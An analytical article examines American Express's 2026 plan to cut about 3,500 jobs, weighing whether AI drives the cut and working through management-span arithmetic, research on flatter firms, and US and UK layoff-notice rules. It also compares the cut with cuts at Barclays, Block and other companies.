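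AI isn't the only possible reason the number of representatives stopped growing. Statementdog's summary of the January call reports that customers were doing more for themselves and that fewer were phoning customer service. It attributes this to the company's technology spending in general, which includes ordinary websites and apps as well as AI. For example, a customer can freeze a lost card in an app without AI, which saves a representative a phone call. If calls were falling, a flat number of representatives is less impressive than it sounds. The remaining calls may be longer and harder, though, since customers can deal with the easy problems themselves. No one can separate these effects unless American Express publishes call volumes and handle times.

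### Faster programming without fewer programmers

Software development is the only area where American Express has quantified AI's effect. Squeri said in July that AI had reduced the cycle time for coding, the time from starting a piece of work to finishing it, by 30% to 40%. He added that this was "really not a savings", because the company was using the time to get to its large backlog of technology projects sooner.

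A software project involves deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved, as well as coding. If coding took up all of a project's time, a team that finished it in 30% to 40% less time could complete about 43% to 67% more projects a year. If coding takes a third of the time and nothing else changes, the same improvement makes the whole project only 10% to 13% shorter. That would help with a backlog, but it wouldn't let a company do without a third of its programmers. Cycle time also measures calendar time, not hours worked, so a task can finish sooner without taking less of anyone's time.

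The backlog protects programmers' jobs for now, because any time they save goes to projects that were already waiting. If the company finished projects faster than it came up with new ones, it would eventually have to find more work for its programmers or employ fewer of them. Squeri did not say how long the backlog would last.

### Marketing, credit and fraud

American Express also uses AI to launch marketing campaigns faster. Squeri called this benefit "time to money", meaning that a campaign brings in revenue sooner. This affects the people who write, design and schedule campaigns, but he didn't mention reducing their number.

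Squeri said the company had used AI in credit, risk and fraud for 15 or 16 years. Much of this work is scoring transactions and applications, for example by estimating how likely a purchase is to be fraudulent. The company handles too many payments for employees to check each one. It is now also trying to use unstructured data, such as documents and written notes, and AI agents that carry out several steps of a task. Squeri expected these to make decisions "a little bit better" and presented them as a way to improve quality, not to employ fewer analysts.

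| Use of AI | Published figure | Jobs it affects | What the company has said about staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for card and travel service | None | Service representatives, travel agents | Number flat, expected to fall by attrition |
| Conversational voice agents | None | Representatives who answer calls | Nothing specific |
| Complaint and dispute tools | None | Complaint and dispute staff | Employees keep the cases that need personal attention |
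| Software development | Coding cycle time down 30–40% | Programmers | Not a saving; they do more projects |
| Marketing campaigns | None | Campaign staff | Nothing specific |
| Credit, risk and fraud | In use for 15–16 years | Credit and fraud analysts | Nothing specific |

Le Caillec singles out managers in explaining the cut, but none of these uses of AI is aimed at them, which is the strongest argument that AI is not replacing the people being cut. AI could take over some of a manager's work, such as compiling reports, planning shifts and approving routine requests, and a company with fewer representatives would eventually need fewer supervisors, but American Express has not given either as a reason for the cut.

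The timing also counts against the replacement explanation. In late July, Squeri said that programming had become faster without saving money and that the customer service workforce would shrink through attrition. By the end of September, the company had booked the restructuring charge. AI would have had to go from producing no clear savings to replacing thousands of employees in about ten weeks. If it had, Le Caillec would have had little reason to describe automation as still to come.

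This argument depends on the company's description of its own plan, and American Express didn't say on the call which teams would lose jobs. If a large share of the 3,500 are representatives or programmers, replacement by AI will become much more plausible, especially if the company also reports that voice agents are handling many of its calls. A breakdown of the eliminated jobs by role would be the most useful evidence.

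### AI agents that shop for customers

On 23 October, Squeri also discussed AI agents that customers, rather than employees, might use to compare and pay for products. American Express has released the ACE developer kit for building such agents, along with purchase protection for agent transactions, according to Statementdog's *美國運通 (AXP) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*.

Squeri said the company was "not going to let assistants run rogue through our system". It will admit outside agents only through two channels it has approved. One is an application programming interface (API), a controlled way for one program to request information or actions from another. The other is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools.

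These rules protect cardholders and shops from software that could misuse an account. They don't explain why American Express needs fewer managers. Squeri also said agents' transaction volumes were still small.

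## How does removing management layers cut jobs, and does it help automation?

Le Caillec said American Express would remove management layers and give the remaining managers more people to supervise. If the same number of people do the work under fewer managers, each manager must have more direct reports, or a wider span of control.

### The arithmetic of a hierarchy

Everyone in a company except the chief executive has one direct manager. Suppose *I* people manage nobody, *M* people are managers and the average manager has *s* direct reports. The total number of direct reports is then *s* × *M*, which equals the number of people other than the chief executive, *I* + *M* − 1. Solving for *M* gives (*I* − 1)/(*s* − 1), which in a large company is about *I*/(*s* − 1).

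Suppose 65,000 of American Express's 78,000 employees manage nobody. If managers have an average of 6 direct reports, the company needs 65,000/5, or 13,000 managers, because on average one of those reports is another manager. With an average of 8, it needs 65,000/7, or about 9,300. The difference of about 3,700 is close to the 3,500 jobs it plans to cut.

American Express has not published how many people each of its managers supervises, and the numbers in this example were chosen to fit a company of its size. The example shows only that the method Le Caillec described could cut this many jobs.

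With six direct reports per manager, about 10,800 of the 13,000 managers are first-level supervisors, who lead the people doing the work. Dismissing every manager above them would cut only about 2,200 jobs, so a cut of 3,500 managers would have to include some first-level supervisors.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a theoretical paper, states that an organisation with fewer levels and the same capacity needs an average span at least as wide as before. In an evenly built hierarchy, the number of non-managers equals the span raised to the power of the number of management layers. For 65,000 people, six layers need a span of about 6.3 and five need about 9.2. Removing one layer would therefore cut around 4,200 managers, more than the 3,500 or so jobs American Express plans to cut in total.

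The result depends heavily on the starting span. The table below assumes that the company has 78,000 employees, that all 3,500 people who leave are managers, and that nobody replaces them.

| Average span now | Managers now | Share of managers cut | Average span afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15,600 | 22% | 6.2 |
| 6 | 13,000 | 27% | 7.8 |
| 8 | 9,750 | 36% | 11.9 |
| 10 | 7,800 | 45% | 17.3 |
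| 12 | 6,500 | 54% | 24.8 |

The last row is close to the US average. *Span of Control*, Harter's article for the polling company Gallup, put the average at 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier. The average is well above the median of five or six because a minority of teams are very large. The formula needs the average, so the median doesn't support the example above.

If American Express managers had teams of the national average size, cutting 3,500 managers would remove more than half of them and leave the rest with about 25 people each. That is hard to believe, so either the company's teams are smaller than the national average or many of the 3,500 manage nobody. Smaller teams are quite possible, since the national average includes workplaces with very large teams.

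Some management jobs could also be cut through attrition. Small firms have often done this, an economist at the payroll company Gusto told Axios (*Middle managers fade as AI rises*, 2025). When a manager leaves, another manager already at the firm takes on the team.

### Why restructure before automating?

Office tasks often spend more time waiting than being worked on. For example, a clerk might take an hour to prepare a refund, then need approval from a team leader, a department head and a director. Each approval takes five minutes, but the request sits in each inbox for a day. Letting the clerk approve small refunds alone would shorten the process by three days without any AI, whereas software that prepares the refund in one minute would shorten it by about an hour.

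If the company automated this process as it stood, programmers would have to build and test three approval steps, with permissions for each manager and reminders for those who were slow to respond. Removing a step later would mean changing the software as well as people's habits. Le Caillec's order avoids building software for steps that will later be removed.

This is a good argument for removing approvals, but a weaker one for removing the people who give them. The company could let the clerk decide and keep the team leader, who would then have more time for other work. Simpler processes justify fewer managers only if approving and reporting took up much of the managers' time. A company that cuts managers but keeps the approvals may even slow down, because each remaining manager has more requests to handle. A manager who goes from six direct reports to eight, for example, gets a third more.

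### What could a company lose?

In many economic models of hierarchy, workers handle common cases and pass unusual ones up to managers, who solve them. For example, a cardholder might dispute a hotel bill after a storm closed the road, and the written rules might not cover it. A team leader who remembers the last such storm knows what to do. The people who later automate disputes need that knowledge too, but if the team leader has left by then, they may not even learn that the problem exists.

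*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this kind of company using AI that makes confident mistakes, so people have to check its work. As the AI improved, the number of workers per expert first fell and then rose. Suppose a disputes team has 100 clerks and 10 experts, and AI takes over the easy cases. The team may then need only 60 clerks but still need all 10 experts for the hard cases, so the ratio drops from ten clerks per expert to six. The ratio rises again once the AI improves and the company hires more knowledgeable clerks, because fewer cases then reach the experts.

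Xu and colleagues conclude that flattening ahead of time is "counterproductive" because it creates bottlenecks in handling exceptions and checking quality just when expert oversight matters more. This is a direct objection to Le Caillec's sequence of flattening first. The objection is weaker if the managers American Express removes mostly approve work and report on it, since the experts in the model solve problems. The model is also theoretical, and nobody has tested it on a company that flattened first.

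*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) presents another model, which is more favorable to wide spans but sets a limit. In it, AI reduces the routine supervision each person needs, but some decisions still need a human. If those decisions take at least 5% of a manager's time for each direct report, a manager can't have more than 20, however good the AI becomes. Spans in this model widen as the firm acquires AI, whereas American Express plans to widen them first.

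Harter reports that 97% of US managers also do non-managerial work, which takes up a median of 40% of their time. At that rate, removing 3,700 managers would leave other people to do the work of about 1,500 full-time employees.

A manager with a 40-hour week would have 24 hours left for managing, which is four hours per person in a team of six, three in a team of eight and two in a team of twelve. Fortune (2026) argued in April that managers drop coaching and mentoring first when their teams double from six to twelve, and that people early in their careers lose the most. This matters particularly for American Express because its regulators had just criticised inexperienced staff and weak training in its anti-money-laundering work.

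Removing management layers also shrinks a company's supply of future leaders, because it leaves fewer posts in which someone can learn to run a slightly larger team. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, found that US public companies with more layers promoted more of their own staff, hired fewer outsiders and more often chose a chief executive from within.

### Do flatter companies perform better?

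The best recent data give little support to the idea that flatter companies are more profitable. Ewens and Giroud used online résumés from 2016 to 2023 to map the hierarchies of more than 3,100 US public companies. They inferred each job's rank from how people moved between jobs, and found an average of about ten layers. These layers are job ranks, and several are held by people who manage nobody, so the number isn't comparable with the five or six management layers in the example above.

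They then compared companies of similar size in the same industry and year. Their estimates imply that a company with twice as many layers had higher overheads and about $119,000 less revenue per employee, an efficiency measure executives often quote, against an average of $586,000. But its return on assets, measured before depreciation, was about 1.6 percentage points higher.

Ewens and Giroud warn that their results are correlations, which don't show that layers cause profits. Profitable companies may just be able to afford more managers. Buying shares in the companies with the most layers and betting against those with the fewest would have earned no significant extra return after adjusting for risk.

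Evidence from Portugal comes closer to showing cause and effect. *Productivity and Organization in Portuguese Firms* (Caliendo, Mion and colleagues, 2020) studied companies that added a management layer after demand or productivity rose. The amount they produced from given inputs rose by about 8%. Productivity measured in revenue fell by about 7% because the companies made so much more that their prices dropped, so that measure alone would have made the extra managers look like a waste.

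These companies were growing, as American Express is, and they added a layer. Removing one wouldn't necessarily lower productivity by 8%, especially at a company that already has too many. But growth alone is usually a reason to add management, so flattening American Express makes sense only if some of its layers are unnecessary or technology reduces the need for them.

### What happened at firms that invested in AI?

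Firms that invested in earlier kinds of AI became somewhat flatter. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) used résumés and job advertisements to track US public companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018, measuring AI investment by the share of employees with AI skills. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share, a large but not extreme increase, was associated with a 1.6% rise in the share of junior staff and falls of 0.8% in middle management's share and 0.7% in senior management's.

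The rise and the two falls nearly cancel out, so the figures are presumably percentage points of the whole workforce. In a company of 78,000, the two falls would come to about 1,200 management jobs over eight years. American Express plans to cut almost three times as many jobs in one programme. The firms that invested in AI were also adding staff overall, so their share of managers could fall without anyone losing a job.

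Ewens and Giroud found a link in the same direction using their own measure. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills was associated with about 6% fewer layers, or roughly half a layer in an average company. The result is significant only at the 10% level, so chance alone would produce a result at least this strong up to one time in ten. They point out that few companies changed their number of layers much during the period, which makes any effect hard to detect.

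Generative AI, which writes text and code, seems to have affected junior staff first. Xu and colleagues cite one study in which early-career employment fell by about 13% after 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment held steady or rose. In another, companies that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% to 10% within six quarters, mainly by hiring less, while senior employment barely changed.

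The two sets of findings don't strictly contradict each other, because they concern different technology and the earlier study's "junior" group includes experienced specialists who manage nobody. But anyone who cites the 2010–2018 results as proof that today's AI makes managers unnecessary has to explain why the newer studies found the losses elsewhere. None of this research tests American Express's proposal to remove management layers first and automate later.

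### What do surveys of managers show?

Managers now oversee more people, though sources disagree about how many. Gusto's payroll records, reported by Axios, show nearly six employees per manager at 8,500 small businesses in 2025, up from a little over three in 2019. Gallup found an average of 12.1 across the whole US workforce, nearly 50% higher than in 2013. Axios noted that AI wasn't clearly replacing managers' work and that the motive seemed to be cutting costs.

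In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry, 41% of employees said their organisation had cut management layers, according to the firm's *The End-of-Year Squeeze on Middle Managers* (2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *Senior leaders shoulder weight of middle management cuts* reported that the survey covered more than 15,000 professionals in ten countries, and that 37% felt "directionless" without managers. Among US employees, 44% reported cuts to management layers and 40% felt directionless, according to CFO Dive.

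Korn Ferry (2026) surveyed more than 16,000 people in 11 markets. In the results, published in September, 42% reported cuts to management roles over the past year, and 39% said they felt directionless because of the lack of managers. Of the managers who remained, 55% said they were exhausted.

Korn Ferry describes the 42% as a share of organisations, but employees answered the questions, and many may work for the same large employers. Losing a few management posts is also a smaller change than losing a layer, so the figures for the two years aren't quite comparable. The announcement gives no exhaustion figure for managers at companies that made no cuts, so the 55% can't show that flattening caused the exhaustion.

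Gallup also examined when large teams work. Managers who spent over 40% of their time on their own tasks were less engaged in their jobs, especially if they had larger teams. Team size made little difference for managers who worked on site. About 70% of employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were highly engaged, whatever the size of their team, compared with about 25% of other employees. Harter suggests weekly conversations of 15 to 30 minutes with each employee, which would take two to four hours a week in a team of eight. That seems manageable, but in a team of 25, 30-minute conversations would take up about half of the 24 hours a week a manager has for managing.

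Harter also found that 37% of managers lead fewer than five people. Merging very small teams can therefore raise the average team size without overloading anyone, and is probably the safest way to flatten a company. Gallup sells tools for choosing and training managers, so it has a financial interest in advising companies to invest in them, but the figures on small teams don't depend on that advice.

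Managers may also matter to automation. Gallup found in a February 2026 study of 23,717 US employees that a manager's support plays a critical role in whether people use AI. Executives may overestimate how much AI tools already help. Korn Ferry found that 79% of chief executives reported greater efficiency from AI, compared with 51% of employees who manage nobody. Makridis found in *The Organizational Transmission of AI* that just over 40% of senior leaders were frequent AI users by early 2026, about twice the share among staff without direct reports.

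### Has flattening worked at other companies?

In June, Fortune (2026) named Meta, Citigroup, CrowdStrike and GitLab among the companies whose restructurings had added to the debate about flatter organisations. It also described Cloudflare, an internet services company that cut about 20% of its workforce while posting record revenue. The cut can't have caused that revenue, because Cloudflare earned it with the old structure.

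There seem to be no published before-and-after measurements of decision speed, errors or the loss of good employees at any of these companies. The effect of removing layers would be hard to isolate because the companies changed their technology and products at the same time.

Consultants are more confident. *McKinsey Urges Firms to Cut Management Layers for AI Efficiency* (Sharma, 2026) reports that McKinsey believes most organisations have two or three management levels too many and that AI agents let leaders handle broader teams. This is the opinion of a firm that advises companies on reorganising, and its count of surplus layers is not a measured result.

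American Express could provide better evidence by publishing how many people each manager oversees before and after the cut, how long typical decisions take, and how many people leave the enlarged teams. It has released none of these figures so far, and Sellers noted that Squeri did not say how the company would support managers whose teams grow.

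## Who will lose their jobs, and how will the public find out?

When American Express announced the cut, it didn't say which teams or countries would lose jobs or when people would leave, EconoTimes noted a day later. On 27 October, Ingham told British readers that the company had 1,500 people at its London office and hadn't said whether any UK jobs would go. No press report since then appears to name a team or a site.

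The company disclosed more about its 2013 cut. It said immediately that travel would lose the most jobs, according to WKAR (2013), a public radio station in Michigan, and Newsday reported that the company would spread the cuts proportionately between the United States and other countries. The only comparable clue in 2026 is the plan to remove management layers, which doesn't identify the departments or countries affected because managers work in all of them.

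American Express probably knows much more about the cuts than it has said, because the severance it had to estimate for its restructuring charge depends on people's pay, length of service and country. It may have good reasons to wait. It may not have told the affected employees yet, and in Britain and much of Europe an employer has to consult staff representatives before it makes a final decision. Publishing a fixed number of redundancies for each country before then could suggest that the consultation was a sham.

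About two-thirds of the company's staff work outside the United States. If it divides the cut in proportion to staff, as it said it would in 2013, about 1,200 of the 3,500 jobs would be in the United States and 2,300 elsewhere. But a cut aimed at managers could affect New York more heavily, because senior managers tend to work at headquarters.

### When does US law require a public notice?

In the United States, the first details of a large layoff often come from a WARN notice, named after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988. This federal law requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs, according to *American Express Layoffs & WARN Notices*, a page on WARN Firehose, which tracks these filings. The employer must notify the workers or their union, the state and the local government, and many states then publish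 the notices.

American Express easily meets the size test, but the law also sets thresholds for each site. In a mass layoff, at least 500 people at one site lose their jobs within 30 days, or at least 50 if they make up a third of the site's staff. If the employer closes the site, or a distinct operating unit within it, the threshold is 50 people. These counts exclude most part-time staff but include managers.

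A cut spread thinly over many sites can therefore stay below the thresholds. If American Express cut 4.5% of the jobs at every site, a site would need more than 11,000 employees to lose 500. The company has about 25,900 employees in the United States, so it could plausibly cut 1,200 jobs there without having to file any federal notices.

Splitting the layoff into batches is a less reliable way to stay under the limit. The law adds together smaller batches at the same site over 90 days, unless the employer can show that they had separate causes. If a site lost 300 people in November and 250 in January, the total of 550 would normally require notice. The law doesn't add together job cuts at different sites.

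New York's stricter law requires employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state to give 90 days' notice of a mass layoff or closure. A mass layoff must affect at least 250 people at a site, or at least 25 if they make up a third of its staff, and a closure counts if it affects at least 25. The table shows what would happen if American Express cut 4.5% of a site's jobs at once without closing a unit.

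| People at the site | Jobs cut | Federal notice required? | New York notice required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | No | No |
| 3,000 | 135 | No | No |
| 6,000 | 270 | No | Yes |
| 12,000 | 540 | Yes | Yes |

A layoff notice is most likely at the company's headquarters in Lower Manhattan, because many managers work there and New York's threshold for requiring a notice is lower than the federal one. American Express has also had large offices in Arizona, Florida and Utah, but those states have no stricter laws of their own, so only the federal thresholds apply.

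### What did earlier notices reveal?

The record from 2015 suggests that layoff notices may cover only a small part of the 2026 cut. American Express announced 4,000 job cuts that January. US WARN layoff notices' *American Express*, a page that collects state filings, lists seven notices from that year, covering 338 people in Florida, Utah and Nebraska. An eighth, from New York, covered 45. The total of 383 is less than a tenth of the announced cut. Many of the 4,000 people worked abroad, but even if only a third of the jobs were in the US, the notices covered less than 30% of them.

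Some of the 383 may not belong to the January plan. The Nebraska notice, for five people, came from the business travel company that American Express had already separated from its own staff. But the trackers also miss notices, which would make the share look too low.

Websites that compile layoff notices miss quite a lot of them. WARN Firehose gives a total of 11 notices covering 682 workers, but its own table lists 15 notices covering 900. The difference matches four notices filed under other names, such as American Express Corporate Services. The table also lacks three Chicago notices from 2001 and 2002, covering 758 people, that appear in US WARN layoff notices. A third site, Layoff Tracker, lists the New York notice with a Manhattan street address but a Florida postcode. Anyone looking for notices about the 2026 cut should check the state labour departments' own lists and search for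 subsidiaries as well as the parent company.

US WARN layoff notices listed no American Express notices more recent than December 2015 when the page was saved on 23 October 2026, the day of the announcement. That fits the Associated Press description of the cuts as the company's first major ones in roughly a decade. The saved copy would not include any notices American Express may have filed since.

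When a notice exists, it can be specific. American Banker's *Amex to Cut 45 Jobs in Enterprise Growth Unit Next Year* took the unit's name, the number of jobs and the dates of the cuts, from 19 February to 13 May 2016, from the New York notice of 20 November 2015. The first departures were due 91 days after the notice. In Florida, where only the federal rule applied, the company gave between 64 and 70 days' notice in 2015.

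The 2015 notices also came out slowly, from 29 January to 11 December. If the new plan follows a similar schedule, details could keep appearing for most of 2027.

Some cuts become public only because employees talk to reporters. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that American Express was cutting jobs in Atlanta some time after it bought Kabbage, a local software company, in 2020. A company spokeswoman told the newspaper that most of the jobs being moved were in customer service, which the company had concentrated in Phoenix and in Sunrise, Florida. Employees said they had heard some positions were going to India. Neither WARN Firehose nor US WARN layoff notices lists an American Express notice dated after 2015.

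That case is relevant to the 2026 cuts because a job can disappear from one office when the company moves it to another, and a WARN notice for the first office wouldn't necessarily reveal the move. If reports of job losses in Phoenix or Sunrise appear, it would be worth checking whether American Express is advertising similar work in India before attributing the losses to AI.

### Will American Express have to say whether AI was a reason?

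The public might learn from New York filings whether automation contributed to the cuts. In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask employers filing a WARN notice whether technological innovation or automation contributed to their layoffs. Employers that answer yes must tell the state's labour department which technology was involved, such as AI or robotics.

The answers have been of little use so far. By early 2026, no employer was known to have answered yes when asked whether AI contributed to its layoffs, although Amazon and Goldman Sachs had both filed notices and their executives had publicly discussed using AI to become more efficient. This could mean that AI had not caused the layoffs, or equally that employers preferred a less controversial explanation, since they choose the reason themselves and the state cannot easily check it.

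American Express could reasonably answer no, because no software has taken over the managers' work, or yes, because Le Caillec gave future automation as one reason for removing them. We would learn much more from a yes than from a no, since the company would be giving AI as a reason to a state agency instead of a television audience. It won't have to answer at all if it doesn't cut enough jobs at any New York site to need a notice.

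Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a broader rule in November 2025. Their AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the US Department of Labor every quarter on jobs lost substantially because of AI, people hired because of it, and vacancies left open because of it. If the bill hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

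The bill's part about vacancies could matter more at American Express than its part about layoffs, because Squeri expects customer service to shrink by attrition. WARN doesn't cover attrition, however many jobs disappear, because nobody is dismissed. The bill would cover it if AI were the main reason, but employers would still judge the cause. A company in Le Caillec's position could argue that managers dismissed before the automation arrived didn't lose their jobs to AI.

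### What about staff outside the United States?

WARN doesn't cover jobs abroad, where most of the cuts will probably fall. The United Kingdom has lower thresholds than WARN but publishes less. An employer that proposes to make at least 20 people redundant at one establishment within 90 days must start consulting their representatives at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days before if it proposes 100 or more redundancies. It must also notify the government, which publishes national totals but usually not the individual forms.

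A 4.5% cut at the London office would be about 68 jobs, enough to require a 30-day consultation. American Express also has a large service centre in Brighton, where it has employed around 3,000 people in the past. The same percentage there would be 135 jobs, requiring a 45-day consultation. Both cuts would be far below the American threshold of 500. Because dozens of people in Britain would have to know about the plans before the first dismissal, news of the cuts there would probably come from staff or their representatives.

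These thresholds also apply to each establishment separately, so ten offices could lose 15 people each without triggering collective consultation. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for a second test that counts redundancies across a whole business, but the government plans to introduce it in 2027, which may be too late for this plan.

Job cuts in India are harder to track from outside the country. American Express has a campus of nearly a million square feet in Gurugram, near Delhi. Indian law requires employers to give notice to many of the workers they lay off and to inform the government, but its definition of a worker excludes people in mainly managerial jobs. A plan to remove management layers could therefore eliminate many jobs in Gurugram without any official notice.

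### What will the next annual report show?

The company's next annual report, due in early 2027, should give its headcount on 31 December 2026, split between US employees and those abroad, as in the last report. If one group shrinks sharply and the other barely changes, that would be the first real evidence of where the cuts fell, although hiring could hide some of them.

The year-end employee total may come too early to show the full effect of the cuts. Someone in New York who received 90 days' notice on 16 November would still be an employee until 14 February, and would normally be counted. The following report, in early 2028, should reflect most of the departures, but it will also reflect hiring during 2027.

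The accounts could give a better idea of the pace of the cuts. A company records the severance it expects to pay as a liability, then reduces the liability as it pays people. For example, if American Express reports that the balance has fallen from $336 million to $200 million, it has paid about 40% of the money, assuming it hasn't changed its estimate. But it may decide that the amount is too small to report separately, since the whole charge is less than a tenth of one quarter's profit.

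Neither the headcount nor the severance balance would show how many of the people who left were managers.

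## Why was the cut grouped with AI-related layoffs elsewhere?

American Express announced its cut a day after the British bank Barclays announced one, and about ten days after the US supermarket chain Kroger did. Both had mentioned AI, so reporters were already covering layoffs linked to it when Le Caillec told CNBC that American Express was preparing for AI. International Business Times' *American Express Becomes the Latest Company To Announce Massive Layoffs* (2026) appeared at 10:13 a.m. Eastern, less than two hours after the earnings call began, and its full headline ended with "Over the AI Boom". Rogers called American Express the "latest financial services heavyweight" to cut jobs because of AI.

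Calling a cut "the latest" implies that the earlier ones had the same cause. Some of those were related to AI, but in quite different ways.

### The same cut on different lists

Reporters grouped American Express with different companies depending on what they thought the cuts had in common. *פיטורים של מעל עשרת אלפים עובדים הוכרזו רק השבוע* (2026), in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, grouped it with Barclays, Volvo and eBay, which had all announced cuts that week, for a total of about 12,000 jobs. The reasons ranged from AI efficiency to weak demand and reorganisation, so the cuts had little in common besides their timing. The total also slightly overstates the number of jobs still to be cut, because 1,000 of the Barclays jobs had gone in the first half of the year.

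24/7 Wall St.'s *American Express cuts 3,500 jobs in bid to contain rising costs* (2026) compared the plan with recent job cuts at Visa. It described both as cost discipline spreading across the payment networks and didn't mention AI. It gave no figure for Visa's cut and no reason from Visa, so the comparison is based on little more than the two companies being in the same business.

The Associated Press left American Express out of a list of nine companies whose layoffs or hiring reductions that year were "tied in some way to massive spending on AI" (Chapman, 2026, *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI*). The story is timed 12:09 p.m. on 23 October, more than three hours after the American Express call began, and the agency was covering the company's results the same day. Chapman may just have finished the list by then. But American Express would have fitted the list badly anyway,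 since there is little evidence that it is cutting payroll to fund AI.

### What did the employers say about AI?

The table compares American Express with six of the companies on Chapman's list. Most of the figures and quotations for those six come from Chapman, but the quotation from Barclays comes from Mawson (2026), *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs*.

The last column uses the four senses of "AI-related" from earlier: replacement, preparation, funding and pretext. It is based on each employer's own account, so pretext can't appear, because no company describes its own reason as an excuse.

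| Company and date (2026) | Jobs and share of staff | What the employer said | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, February | More than 4,000, about 40% | A "significantly smaller team" can do more with the tools it is building | Replacement, partly still to come |
| Meta, April | About 8,000, about 10% | The cut is for efficiency and allows new investments | Funding |
| Standard Chartered, May | More than 15% of back-office staff by 2030 | "scaling practical uses of automation, advanced analytics and artificial intelligence" | Replacement, mostly still to come |
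| Coinbase, no date given | About 14% | "many of our workflows are being automated" | Replacement and preparation |
| Kroger, October | 3,000 corporate jobs over three years, 0.7% of all staff | "Technology is reshaping what's possible" | Preparation |
| Barclays, 22 October | About 5,000, about 5% | "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive" | Replacement for some developers, unclear for the rest |
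| American Express, 23 October | About 3,500, about 4.5% | "to prepare for AI" | Preparation |

Meta is the clearest case of a company cutting jobs to help fund AI, but the savings are small compared with its spending. The company has warned investors that its 2026 expenses could reach $169 billion, mainly because of infrastructure and pay, especially for AI experts. If each of the 8,000 jobs cost $500,000 a year, which is probably a high estimate, cutting them would save $4 billion, or about 2.4% of those expenses. The layoffs can't pay for much of the AI programme, though they may reassure investors that Meta is economising somewhere. Chapman also cites a Bloomberg report that Meta will leave about 6,000 jobs unfilled, which a count of layoffs would miss.

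Kroger linked its cut to AI less clearly than its place on the list suggests. In a memo to employees, chief executive Greg Foran wrote about adopting new capabilities and reducing duplicated work. He also said the company would look at "where work is best fit to be done", which could mean moving some of it to other offices or to contractors. If so, people elsewhere will still do some of the work of the 3,000 jobs. The cut is less than 1% of Kroger's 409,000 employees, but it may be a large share of its corporate staff.

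Other companies on the list fit the description of an AI layoff even less well. Microsoft planned to offer voluntary buyouts to about 8,750 US employees. Snap, which owns Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs and told regulators that it wanted to use "increased operational efficiencies" to reach a profit sooner. The passage that Chapman quotes doesn't mention AI. Pinterest said it would move resources into AI-focused roles, but it was also changing how it sold its services.

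### Block's cut and American Express's shares

Block, which owns the payment businesses Square and Cash App, gave the most direct explanation. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," chief executive Jack Dorsey told shareholders. He attributed the cut of more than 4,000 people to AI, and did not mention weak sales or a merger in the passages that Chapman quotes. But he also referred to "the tools we're building", so some of the software meant to make the smaller team sufficient may not have been finished.

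Block announced the cut with its annual results at the end of February. American Express's shares fell almost 8% on Friday 27 February, according to finanzen.at's *Why American Express Stock Plummeted on Friday* (2026), which attributed the fall to fear that new competitors could disrupt an established card company. At the October share price, 8% of American Express is worth about $17 billion. The fall was around three times the 2.7% drop before trading opened on 23 October, so investors seem to have reacted more strongly to Block's job cut than to American Express's own.

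The fear is partly reasonable. If Block can do with 6,000 people what used to take 10,000, it can charge shops less or spend more on winning customers, and American Express, with 78,000 employees, starts to look expensive. But a smaller team at Block doesn't make American Express's cardholder perks less attractive. Shops that use Square can also accept American Express cards, so the two companies are partners as well as competitors.

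The fall may have had another cause, which finanzen.at doesn't mention. American Express lends to many well-paid office workers. If investors took Block's announcement as a sign that such people would soon lose their jobs to AI, they had reason to expect less spending on the cards and more missed payments. One day's share price isn't enough to show which of the two worries caused the fall, or whether something else did.

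The February fall may have pushed American Express towards its own cut, because it gave the company a reason to show investors that it had a plan for AI. Block's shares were up 19% for the year by October, and Chapman credits the layoff announcement, though many other things can move a share price over eight months. But unlike Dorsey, Squeri didn't present his cut as a result of AI, and no one at American Express has publicly linked it to the February fall.

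### Barclays and the union

Barclays looks like the closest match. It announced a cut of about 5% of its workforce a day before American Express, also alongside good results. Its quarterly profit before tax rose 12%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Barclays to Cut About 5,000 Jobs as Executives Cite AI Productivity Gains* (2026), a blog post summarising a Guardian report. As at American Express, its executives differed on how much AI had to do with the cut.

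The bank said it was seeking "organisational simplification and technology change efficiency driven by AI". Banks commonly use "change" to mean building and altering their systems, as opposed to running them. On that reading, "driven by AI" applies only to making software projects cheaper, not to the organisational simplification. Finance director Anna Cross's remark about fewer developers fits this reading well, but it's easy to read the statement as saying that AI is behind the whole reorganisation.

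Cross said that around 60% of the group's "actions" related to support functions, including fewer developers. Chapman reported this as 60% of the job cuts, which would be 3,000 jobs. The two may be close, but a restructuring action could also be closing an office or ending a contract. Cameron (2026), in *AI is coming for bankers*, wrote that support functions meant "fewer developers", but Cross had given developers only as an example, and a bank's support functions normally also cover finance, legal affairs and human resources. Someone who read only the later versions could conclude that AI was replacing 3,000 programmers, which Cross never said.

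Chief executive C. S. Venkatakrishnan gave no number when asked how many of the cuts were directly linked to AI. He said investment in technology and simpler processes were driving "the bulk of the efficiency gains" so far, with AI as the "icing on the cake".

The savings figures also suggest that a lot more than AI is involved. Barclays expects the programme to save more than £1.1 billion in 2027, before any offsetting costs. That is more than £220,000 for each of the 5,000 jobs, far more than most support staff cost, so a good part of the savings must come from something other than the job cuts. The restructuring will cost about £600 million this year, roughly twice the earlier estimate, according to 财联社's *巴克莱宣布裁员5000人，英国工会斥其以AI为借口抛弃员工* (2026). The same report describes the cut as an important part of controlling costs, after investors complained about the bank's spending in the first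 half.

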